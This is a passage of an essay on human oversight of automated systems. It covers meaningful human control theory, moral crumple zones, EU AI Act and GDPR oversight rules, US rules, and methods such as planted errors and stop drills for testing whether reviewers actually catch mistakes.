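In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory with two conditions, building on a philosophical account of when an action is a person's own. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects, as well as the moral stakes.

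One relevant reason for the payment agent to track is that money should go to the people the company owes. An agent that holds a payment when a supplier's bank details have just changed tracks that reason better than one that pays on schedule regardless. For tracing, the company needs somebody who knows that the agent can pay a forged invoice, and whose decision to use it anyway led to the payments.

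Neither condition requires approval, so an agent that runs without approvals could satisfy both if its limits and supervisors respond to the right reasons. An approval gate can fail both if reviewers approve everything without checking and nobody in the company understands how the agent fails.

Tracking is the harder condition for limits set in advance to meet. A €20,000 cap restricts the loss but doesn't respond to reasons. If the police announce that a supplier is a fraud, an agent with a cap will go on paying until it reaches the cap or somebody intervenes. A live supervisor who reads the news can make the arrangement as a whole respond to it, even though the software can't.

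Researchers at Delft University of Technology, including van den Hoven, later turned the theory into four requirements for designers, which TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022) summarises. The system should have explicit boundaries that cover what it ought to do as well as what it can do. People and software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The people responsible must have the ability and authority to bring the system back within its boundaries. Each of the system's actions needs an identifiable link to a decision by someone aware of their moral responsibility for it.

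The payment agent could meet all four without a person seeing each payment. The researchers add that meaningful human control is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient, since people can fully control a system and use it for something society finds unacceptable.

### Wood's defence of unsupervised weapons

Wood thinks even these conditions ask too much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood offers a thermostat as a counterexample. If he sets his office to 72°F and a colleague with a medical condition visits, the thermostat can't respond to his new moral reason to turn up the heat. Wood argues that it is still under his control, and that if the colleague falls ill, he is at fault for forgetting to adjust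 it.

He applies this to weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. Following Sean Welsh, he distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control over the policy loop is enough if the people who launch the weapon understand it well.

His example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not reliably from a bulldozer. A competent commander would therefore keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when the farmers are at home. She would also limit how far it can fly and how long it can search. If it still hits a bulldozer, that is a risk she chose to take, much as a soldier does when he throws a grenade into a building without knowing exactly who is inside.

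Wood calls such a weapon *will-extending*, because it carries out what a person has already decided. He contrasts it with *will-offloading* systems, which lead people to adopt a machine's judgement instead of their own. Software that recommends targets can have this effect even if an officer authorises every strike. On this view, someone who spends 20 seconds approving a name from Lavender's list may exercise less control than someone who launches a tank-hunting weapon into an empty desert.

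Baum and Laux make a related distinction between *complementary* and *hybrid* judgement, which is separate from who approves what. A person's judgement can complement a machine's, as when a radiologist examines a scan and the patient's history herself after software has flagged an abnormality. Judgement is hybrid when the machine is part of a person's thinking and she could not have formed the same judgement without it, as when a surgeon operates with digital images laid over the patient's body. The radiologist and the surgeon may both be gates, but only the radiologist offers much of an independent check.

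The grenade comparison is the most vulnerable part of Wood's argument. A grenade explodes within seconds, so the situation has barely changed since the soldier threw it. If a weapon searches for an hour, the tank's crew may start to surrender in that time, or a family may drive a tractor into the area. Wood is right that the law expects people, not weapons, to weigh such reasons not to attack, but no person can weigh them after launch, and the reasons that matter may appear only then.

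He could answer that the commander should set a shorter time and a smaller area. That works well for a weapon that searches one empty valley for five minutes, but poorly for one that roams a town for a day. His argument therefore permits some unsupervised weapons, but which ones depends on how quickly the commander's knowledge goes out of date.

Wood's idea of control is also broad. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is merely using it with gross negligence. If so, knowing that a weapon is under control helps us decide whom to blame, but not much in deciding whether anyone should launch it. Wood more or less accepts this, saying that he isn't necessarily arguing for such weapons, that other legal and ethical principles may rule many of them out, and that he assumes armies are acting in good faith. Good faith is a lot to assume when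 writing rules that armies will have to follow under pressure.

### The moral crumple zone

Tracing requires a person who understood the system and chose to use it, but nominal oversight provides someone else to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them, and described how people can assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnographic research, explains that in the "moral" version, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

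The payment company's gate would put 38 people in this position. If they catch 13.6% of wrong payments, a reviewer who works 220 days a year will approve about 60 of the wrong ones, worth €120,000 in total, and her name will be on each. Her manager can truthfully say that she had the invoice in front of her and 90 seconds to read it. Her manager can also say that she should have been more careful, even though the company could have known from the start that most people in her position would miss most of the errors.

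Some operators who take the blame fall outside this category. The operator in the Tempe crash could probably have prevented it or made it less severe by watching the road. But Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking and done too little about the inattention that such work encourages, so blaming her alone would still protect the people who designed the arrangement.

Ordinary users can end up in the same position. Mitchell and colleagues note that commercial chatbots come with a warning that the system can make mistakes and advice to check important information. The warning is honest, and it is enough for a restaurant recommendation. But it also makes the user the overseer, when she may have consulted the chatbot because she didn't know the answer.

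### Whom people blame

Researchers can test whether the public would blame a powerless overseer. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments with a total of 780 people. Participants read about a hospital patient who died because an AI system misjudged how urgently the patient needed treatment. They then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

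The first experiment, with 260 people, compared three arrangements: the nurse had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants rated her responsibility about the same in the first two cases. They rated it far lower in the third, presumably because they saw little reason to blame someone who could do nothing. Ratings for the IT staff and the board also changed only in the third case, though by less. The AI system's rating stayed the same throughout.

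In the second experiment, with 520 people, the system also either met or failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions. Whether it met them affected how people rated the IT staff and the board, but had no detectable effect on how they rated the nurse. The paper calls the effect on the staff and board "pronounced", which seems too strong, since it accounts for only about 2% to 3% of the variation in the ratings.

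A company that moves its staff from a gate to live supervision should therefore not expect outsiders to blame them less, even if they now have only moments to act. Outsiders may still blame them even when the system is badly designed. These results come from one hospital story, though, and they concern whom people blame, not who deserves it. A more direct test of Elish's idea would vary how much time or information the nurse had.

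If people judge overseers this way, an employer owes them some protection. It could tell reviewers in writing which errors it expects them to miss and, when something goes wrong, investigate the arrangement before the individual. Chiodo and colleagues also want the law to recognise that many failures are beyond the overseer's control and to assign responsibility accordingly.

### Who has to prove that oversight works

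Nominal oversight is harmful even before anything goes wrong, because it can make a bad system look acceptable. An official's signature on a refusal suggests that somebody considered the case. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies then legitimize flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

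Green would replace this with oversight by institutions, in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews the justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without approval.

Green asks for evidence only about the oversight that an agency proposes, so this requirement need not keep out systems that do more good than harm. Flint's pipe-finding tool beat human judgement, and it would have been perverse to ban it because nobody had shown that an engineer could catch its mistakes. A city could propose no oversight and defend such a tool on its record, but it could not answer doubts about the tool by pointing to an engineer whose performance nobody had tested.

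Evidence about oversight can be gathered before anyone uses the system, so demanding it that early need not be unfair. Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous commands without letting any of those commands run. A city could likewise test its reviewers on old applications with known mistakes before any family depends on them. Such a test will miss very rare failures, so the city would still have to introduce the system gradually.

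Johann Laux, Baum's co-author, largely supports Green's approach but points out that some things are much easier to prove than others. Most people agree that fewer deaths and injuries are better, but they disagree about what makes a set of housing decisions fair, and a report full of figures may give the false impression that the question is settled.

The second stage suits some decisions better than others. A public vote on the software that decides housing benefit is reasonable, because applicants can't go to another provider. A vote would be excessive for a private company's payment agent, where an auditor or the company's bank could examine the evidence instead.

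Green's burden of proof is therefore justified, as long as it applies to the claim that human oversight makes the system safe. If a system would be unacceptable without that oversight, whoever wants to deploy it should do so only after showing that the oversight works. They can also say when a system is acceptable without oversight, so that nobody is given a pointless job and blamed when the system fails.

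### Who should choose

Someone who bears the consequences of her own mistakes can reasonably choose her own arrangement. A programmer who lets a coding agent run unattended on her own laptop mostly risks her own files. On a computing cluster she shares with colleagues, the agent may delete their work, so they should have a say too.

The people who choose an oversight mode often gain from speed, while others suffer from the errors. A city that automates housing decisions saves on staff, and an insurer that reviews claims in batches saves on doctors. Even the payment company's calculations leave out the supplier who can't pay her staff because her money went to a stranger. This can happen without malice when an organisation weighs the effects on itself more carefully than the effects on others.

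Laux borrows a remedy from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust a democracy because it *institutionalises distrust*. Its elections, courts and divided powers allow for incompetent or self-serving officials. Laux proposes designing AI oversight to allow likewise for overseers who lack the skill to do the job or have reasons not to do it well.

In the housing office, this would mean the city has to justify the arrangement publicly and reveal how it works. Refused applicants could appeal, and ultimately go to court. Whoever audits the reviewers would have limited powers, and would serve only one fixed term so that they don't go easy on the city in the hope of being hired again. For some decisions, several people would have to decide together, in case one of them is careless or corrupt.

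Laux acknowledges that these safeguards can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years takes her experience with her. Groups can also polarise or amplify their members' mistakes, and two reviewers are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgement. The safeguards also take time, so it makes sense to apply them when the city chooses or changes the arrangement, and on appeal, rather than to each of the 1,000 decisions.

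He was thinking mainly of public institutions, but companies can adopt parts of the idea. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram in panels of five. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had removed. Meta set up the board itself, so it is a weaker check than a court, but its members don't have to keep up with the flow of posts and can take time over each case.

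Outside scrutiny matters more when software makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. If software decides every application for housing benefit in a city, the threshold its supplier chose is in effect housing policy. The supplier profits from selling the software and the housing office saves on staff, so neither is well placed to settle alone which decisions should wait for a person. The city's voters and the applicants have a better claim to make that choice.

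## What the law requires of human oversight

A European city that let software decide housing benefit would come under two EU laws on human oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions about people since 2018. The AI Act adds duties for whoever makes or uses the system, but these do not apply yet.

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI in certain regulated products. The housing office is the better example here, because the payment agent would probably fall outside both laws. Paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list, and most suppliers are companies, not people.

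### What the maker must provide

The current wording of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the firms that develop a system or sell it as their own) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including when a system is misused in foreseeable ways. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

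As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

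None of this requires human review before an output takes effect. An overseer who reviews the output beforehand can disregard it, and one who reviews it later may still be able to reverse it.

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it sets no time limit for doing so. Uber's test car in Tempe had a red knob that disengaged the software, which would arguably have satisfied the clause on stopping regardless of where the operator was looking. The requirement of a safe state is more demanding, because a system can halt somewhere unsafe, as robotaxis did when they stalled in San Francisco's junctions.

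The clause on automation bias is probably the weakest. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, a warning did not change how much people relied on the system. A provider might satisfy the clause by putting a warning in the manual, which would not improve the reviewing.

The only number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Either person can prevent the deployer from acting on a false match by refusing to confirm it.

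How much the second person adds depends on how often each of them catches a false match. If each catches 80% and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. If each catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, together they catch about 25%, or less if they tend to miss the same ones. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where someone could lose their liberty because of a false match.

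### What the user must provide

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

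Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The deployer therefore largely decides how many cases each reviewer handles, although it would be hard to argue that a reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case has the necessary support.

This general wording can still rule out some bad arrangements. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Those advisers would have lacked the support and authority that Article 26 requires.

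Incentives are harder to deal with, because training can't make an overseer try to reduce risk while her employer rewards her for doing the opposite. The EDPS also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number they issued. The EDPS therefore adds a condition that is not in Article 26, that the overseer should have "fitting intentions", meaning that she is actually trying to reduce the risk.

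### When the duties apply

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to start in August 2026 and now start on December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

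Older systems get more time, or may never have to comply. If a private employer starts using a hiring system in November 2027, the duties will apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. A public authority with an older system has until August 2, 2030 to comply. The exception gives companies a reason to buy early and then change the software as little as possible, even though it may need correcting.

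### When a human decision counts as automated

Until December 2027, the GDPR is the more important of the two laws for the housing office. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people must have safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to challenge the result.

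The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult to interpret. If one employee clicking "confirm" were enough to make a decision human, any organisation could avoid the article by hiring someone to do that.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

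The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in the law, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have owed the applicant an explanation under these rules.

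As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out, the court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. So the housing office can't wait for a complaint before checking whether its decisions are lawful.

A human signature at the end is therefore not enough. The Dutch government concluded in a paper to the Dutch parliament that Article 22 applies if a decision depends mainly on an automated score, even though a person takes the final step. But the judgment did not quantify "strongly". Article 22 clearly applies to a bank that refuses 98% of low scorers, but it is unclear whether it applies to one that reads their payslips and refuses 60%.

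The Dutch data protection regulator has tried to describe what a person must contribute to a decision. Its consultation paper, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), equates a "solely" automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. The final guidance, published in July 2025, requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In the housing office, a reviewer contributes something by reading the applicant's letter about her child's illness, but mostly repeats the software's work by checking that it added up her income correctly.

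The regulator had already applied the idea to software that selects people for inspection, such as benefit claimants whose files look suspicious. In its advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted such selection without a specific law if a person then meaningfully assesses each case. The organisation must also check for discrimination beforehand and periodically afterwards. The person assessing the cases can hardly correct the selection itself, because she never sees the people the software passed over.

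If operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to oversee it accordingly. This goes further than asking what the reviewer looked at. Its report disclaims any legal interpretation, so this is advice, but it fits the reasoning in SCHUFA.

Heavy reliance is difficult to prove, though. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether they rejected the right recommendations. The Dutch draft, as quoted by PPC Land, reasonably treats the share of outputs that an assessor rejects as a "starting point for further investigation".

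### Two housing offices

Suppose one housing office has a person confirm every refusal. It has plenty of reviewers, all trained and free to overrule the software, and each spends 20 minutes on a file. They correct four of 30 wrong refusals, roughly the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

This gate would probably pass under the AI Act. The system lets reviewers understand and override it, and the office has given them training, authority and time. A regulator could argue that people who miss 26 mistakes out of 30 are not overseeing the system "effectively", but the law sets no minimum catch rate.

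The GDPR might not help the 26 families either, because Article 22 covers only decisions made without real human involvement. If the reviewers confirmed refusals without thinking, the decisions would probably count as automated. But these reviewers read each file and consider things the software left out, so the law would probably treat the decisions as theirs, even if they were wrong.

A second office lets the software grant or refuse benefits within minutes, under limits set in advance. The software may refuse only for reasons that are clear from the records, such as an income above the legal maximum, and must pass everything else to a person. Staff watch the refusal rate and can pause the software or reverse a decision.

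The second office could also satisfy Article 14, which does not require a person to approve each decision. Its case would be weaker if staff could not reverse a mistake in time, for instance because the family had already lost its home. Under the GDPR, its decisions are plainly automated. Consent and contract are poor grounds for automating decisions about a benefit that people need and the state owes them, so the office would need a law that permits the arrangement and protects applicants.

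Article 22 therefore puts the heavier burden on the office that openly automates its decisions. That is defensible, because people applying to that office would otherwise have nobody to listen to them. But it also gives the city a reason to put a person in front of the software even if she doesn't improve the decisions, and neither law requires the city to check whether she does.

### The United States

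As of the end of 2026, the United States has no general law like Article 14 or Article 22. Its binding rules come from individual states and from regulators of particular fields, and some of the clearest concern health insurance.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover older and disabled Americans, also require a clinician with relevant expertise to review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

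California's rule lists what the doctor has to consider but sets no minimum time. A review of 1.2 seconds, the average that ProPublica reported at Cigna, would still violate it, because nobody can consider a patient's history that fast. The rule would be much harder to enforce against a doctor who opens every file for 20 seconds.

California's privacy regulator has written a broader rule, which covers technology that replaces human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Businesses already using such technology must comply by January 1, 2027. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the Dutch approach, but the consequences of failing it are milder. A business without such a person can still automate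 these decisions if it tells people and lets them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human.

### Whether the law should set numbers

The main rules so far mostly leave the organisation to decide how fast an overseer must respond, how many cases she may handle and how many mistakes she must catch.

| Rule | Response time | Caseload | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not set | Not set, but two people must confirm a biometric match | Not set |
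| AI Act, Article 26 | Not set | Left to the deployer | Not set |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| California's health insurance rule | No minimum for a review | Not set | Not set |
| California's driverless car rules | 30 seconds to answer the emergency services | Not set | Not set |
| US rules on cervical smears | Not set | 100 slides a day | 90% on a yearly test |

The last row predates modern AI. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers in cervical smears, and Congress tightened the law in 1988. Under the federal rules that followed, one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes a slide. Examiners must score at least 90% on a yearly test, and another person must re-examine at least a tenth of the smears they judge normal.

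Numerical rules suit smears because the slides are much alike, but other tasks vary more. In an EDPS example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes a moment, but judging whether it shows a driving offence takes longer. A single legal minimum would be too long for the first task or too short for the second. The EDPS asks only for "appropriate and sufficient time", and in a checklist (EDPS, 2026) it likewise asks for oversight in proportion to the risk.

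A fixed minimum catch rate could also forbid useful checks. The payment company gains from reviewing its riskiest payments if reviewers catch more than about 4% of the wrong ones, but a legal minimum of 50% could rule that review out. Reviewers can meet a minimum review time by leaving a file open without reading it.

One argument for numerical limits is that a flexible standard lets the organisation that pays the reviewers decide, at least at first, whether it has hired enough of them. Limits are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can count slides in an afternoon, while a dispute over what counts as "necessary support" can last for years. A limit also protects the overseer, who can refuse any case above it without having to argue.

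Numerical limits can also be tailored to each person. The smear rules forbid laboratories from treating 100 slides as a target. Laboratories must set a limit for each examiner based on her performance and reassess it every six months. The yearly test is a weaker safeguard because it has only ten slides and the examiner knows she is being tested.

Fixed caps make sense for work as repetitive as this. For most AI systems, a better rule would require the organisation to set its own response time, caseload and catch rate, justify them with evidence and answer for missing them. The first housing office would then have to defend correcting four wrong refusals out of 30. Measuring a figure like that would cost money. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments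 on whether oversight works, and only the experiments would reveal that figure.

The EU could encourage deployers to measure what their reviewers catch, and it wouldn't need to amend the AI Act to do so. The Commission has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and it could include this recommendation in them. The guidelines wouldn't be legally binding, but a deployer that ignored them could expect to be asked why.

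## Testing whether the oversight is real

To test whether its oversight works, a deployer needs a definition of working oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls an overseer effective if she meets four conditions. She has *causal power* if she can change the outcome, and *epistemic access* if she knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it. She has *self-control* if she can choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent. She has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risk.

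On this account, an overseer who has power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for what happens. So if a test shows that she lacks one of the three, that is a reason not to blame her.

| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The share of staged errors that she stops in time |
| Epistemic access | The share of planted errors she catches, the good cases she wrongly refuses, and the facts she can get from outside the system |
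| Self-control | Whether her speed and catch rate hold up at peak load and late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | What her job rewards, and how much more work it is to refuse than to approve |

Intentions are the hardest to measure, but testers can observe some of the pressures on them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand. A tester can record, for example, whether approving takes one click while refusing takes a ten-minute form.

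Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much of each condition is enough. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always claim afterwards that it was the best possible. The payment company should therefore write down its pass marks before testing, for example that reviewers deal with 95% of alerts before the recall deadline and catch half of the planted errors.

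### Stop drills and late decisions

A stop drill starts with a staged error and ends when the error can no longer cause harm. The payment company could fake a change to a supplier's bank details so that the agent sends €2,000 to an account the company owns under another name. The drill measures the time from that change until the money is back, which includes the time taken to notice and understand the error as well as to recall the payment.

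Drills should be unannounced, and some should take place at lunch or when the manager who has to agree is away. The tester should confirm the result with the bank, not from the agent's log. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. Zhu and Cai (2026) likewise warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of control in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.

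A handful of successful drills is weak evidence. If one response in ten is too slow, five drills will all succeed 59% of the time. The company would need 29 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

The company's own records contain far more cases. For each alert, the tester compares the time of the decision with the last moment it could have helped, and counts any alert that nobody opened as late. With one reviewer and 36 alerts an hour, the queue model predicts about 68 late cases among the day's 360. If the log has many more, the reviewer is slower than the company assumed or the alerts arrive in bunches. At a gate, where the payment waits for the reviewer, the tester instead looks for decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the file.

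### False bombs at the airport

Someone can respond in time and still miss an error. To measure how often that happens, the tester has to plant errors, much as airports plant fake threats using *threat image projection*. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was fake. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

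Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the false threats on average. They had 51 of the airport's screeners rate 600 of the images for realism. About 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not leave it.

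Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how well the screeners would detect real threats. But even if they caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others, so the unrealistic images can't have raised the score much. A carefully hidden weapon may still be harder to find than any of the test images. Riz à Porta and colleagues trust the scores more for comparing screeners with one another.

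Test results are also useless if nobody collects them. The GAO, which audits US federal agencies, found in 2016 that some American airports had not reported their screeners' test results as required. It attributed the missing results for projected threats to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. The Transportation Security Administration had itself judged the pass rates from one of its covert tests unreliable.

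### How many errors to plant

Suppose the payment company plants 100 wrong payments among the alerts over several weeks, and software cancels any that the reviewer lets through. She catches 50. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence, is roughly

*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

where *p* is the share she caught and *n* is the number of plants. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points, so her true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If she had caught 10 out of 20, the margin would be about 22 points. To get it down to 5 points, the company would need nearly 400 plants.

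The number needed depends on what the company has to decide. A gate on every payment breaks even at a catch rate of 50%, and 100 plants can't show whether reviewers who catch about half are just above that or just below it. A gate on the riskiest 600 payments breaks even at about 4%, so 10 catches out of 20 are plenty. (The formula fails at the extremes. If she catches none of 20, it gives a margin of zero, although a reviewer with a true catch rate of 14% would do that badly one time in twenty.)

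Scores for individuals are much less reliable. If ten reviewers get ten planted cases each, a score of five out of ten has a margin of error of 31 percentage points either way, so the company shouldn't discipline the lowest scorer on that basis.

### How plants mislead

Planted errors can be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that inserted 100 errors into psychology papers, but the models found them so easily that the test was useless. Making harder errors meant deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its key measure. In a test of payment oversight, the equivalent might be an invoice with no matching order. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a better-controlled design that uses subtle, clear and blatant errors, puts only a few in each copy of a paper, and includes clean copies to reveal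 false alarms.

Planted errors can also be too frequent. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, as Wolfe's group found in luggage-screening experiments, so a reviewer who sees a planted error every few minutes will catch a larger share of errors than she would on an ordinary day.

Planting may also change her performance by teaching her what to look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for two rare letters and planted extra examples. In one experiment, students found the letter planted most often 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5% without plants, but did not clearly improve at finding the letter planted less often. In another, students got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. If the company plants only wrong account numbers, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but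 not duplicate invoices, and the company won't learn this from the test.

Finally, plants take time. The live supervisor gets 36 alerts an hour and can handle only 40. Five plants a day would raise the share of alerts she reaches too late from 19% to 23%, which could cost the company about €1,050 a day in real payments. Twenty would raise it to 43%. For every plant it adds, the company should pass one ordinary alert to a colleague.

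### Peak load and independent facts

Suppose 50 alerts an hour arrive for two hours at the end of the month. After those two hours, 20 alerts are waiting, and she will need another half an hour to get through them, which is too late for the last one. A monthly average would hide this, so the tester should calculate the share of late cases separately for the busiest hours.

Some plants should also go into those hours and the end of the shift. If she catches fewer of them then than on a quiet morning, the problem is probably self-control, because she evidently knows what to look for. The comparison needs a lot of plants, because even with 100 in each period and catch rates near 50%, only a difference of more than about 14 percentage points would be clear.

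The tester also needs to find out whether the reviewer has any facts that don't come from the agent. For a sample of decisions, he lists everything on her screen and its source. If the invoice summary, the account number and the risk warning all come from the agent, she can check only whether the agent's information is consistent. He can test this by planting false account numbers that match throughout the agent's records and conflict only with last month's bank statement. If she catches other errors but none of these, she needs the bank statement rather than more training.

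Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a useful way to sort the misses by cause. The relevant fact may have been unavailable, or the overseer may have failed to notice it or misjudged what it meant. Their template for documenting an arrangement can also help find faults before any test. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that responsibility might get lost between two overseers.

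### Reading the override rate

Many organisations already record how often reviewers overrule the system, and it is tempting to use that figure instead of planting errors. Suppose reviewers refuse six of the riskiest 600 payments, or 1%. All of these situations fit:

| Wrong payments among the 600 | Wrong ones refused | Good ones refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 6 | 0 | 10% |
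| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0% |

The company can't tell from the rate alone whether the system is good or the reviewer is inattentive. Checking the six refusals would reveal the case in the bottom row. To tell the other two apart, the company has to plant errors or have someone recheck a sample of the approvals.

Even a catch rate needs the false alarms beside it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines the two with a formula from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise:

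*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and a higher *d′* means that the reviewer is better at telling wrong payments from good ones. (A rate of 0% or 100% would make *d′* infinite, so with few plants one adds half a catch to the number caught and one to the number planted, and does the same for false alarms.)

Say Anna catches 50% of wrong payments and refuses 1% of good ones, while Ben catches 80% and refuses 7%. Both have a *d′* of about 2.3, so they are equally good at spotting errors, but Ben objects on weaker evidence. Among the riskiest 600 payments, he would stop about two more wrong ones a day than Anna and hold up about 36 more good ones. His approach is worth it if each needless refusal costs less than about €120. Anna needs permission to object more often, whereas a reviewer with a low *d′* needs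 better information or training.

Agreement rates can hide a change in how much evidence people want before they object to an AI system. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people using two systems may be equally accurate and agree with them equally often, even though one system's design has caused such a change.

### When nobody has defined an error

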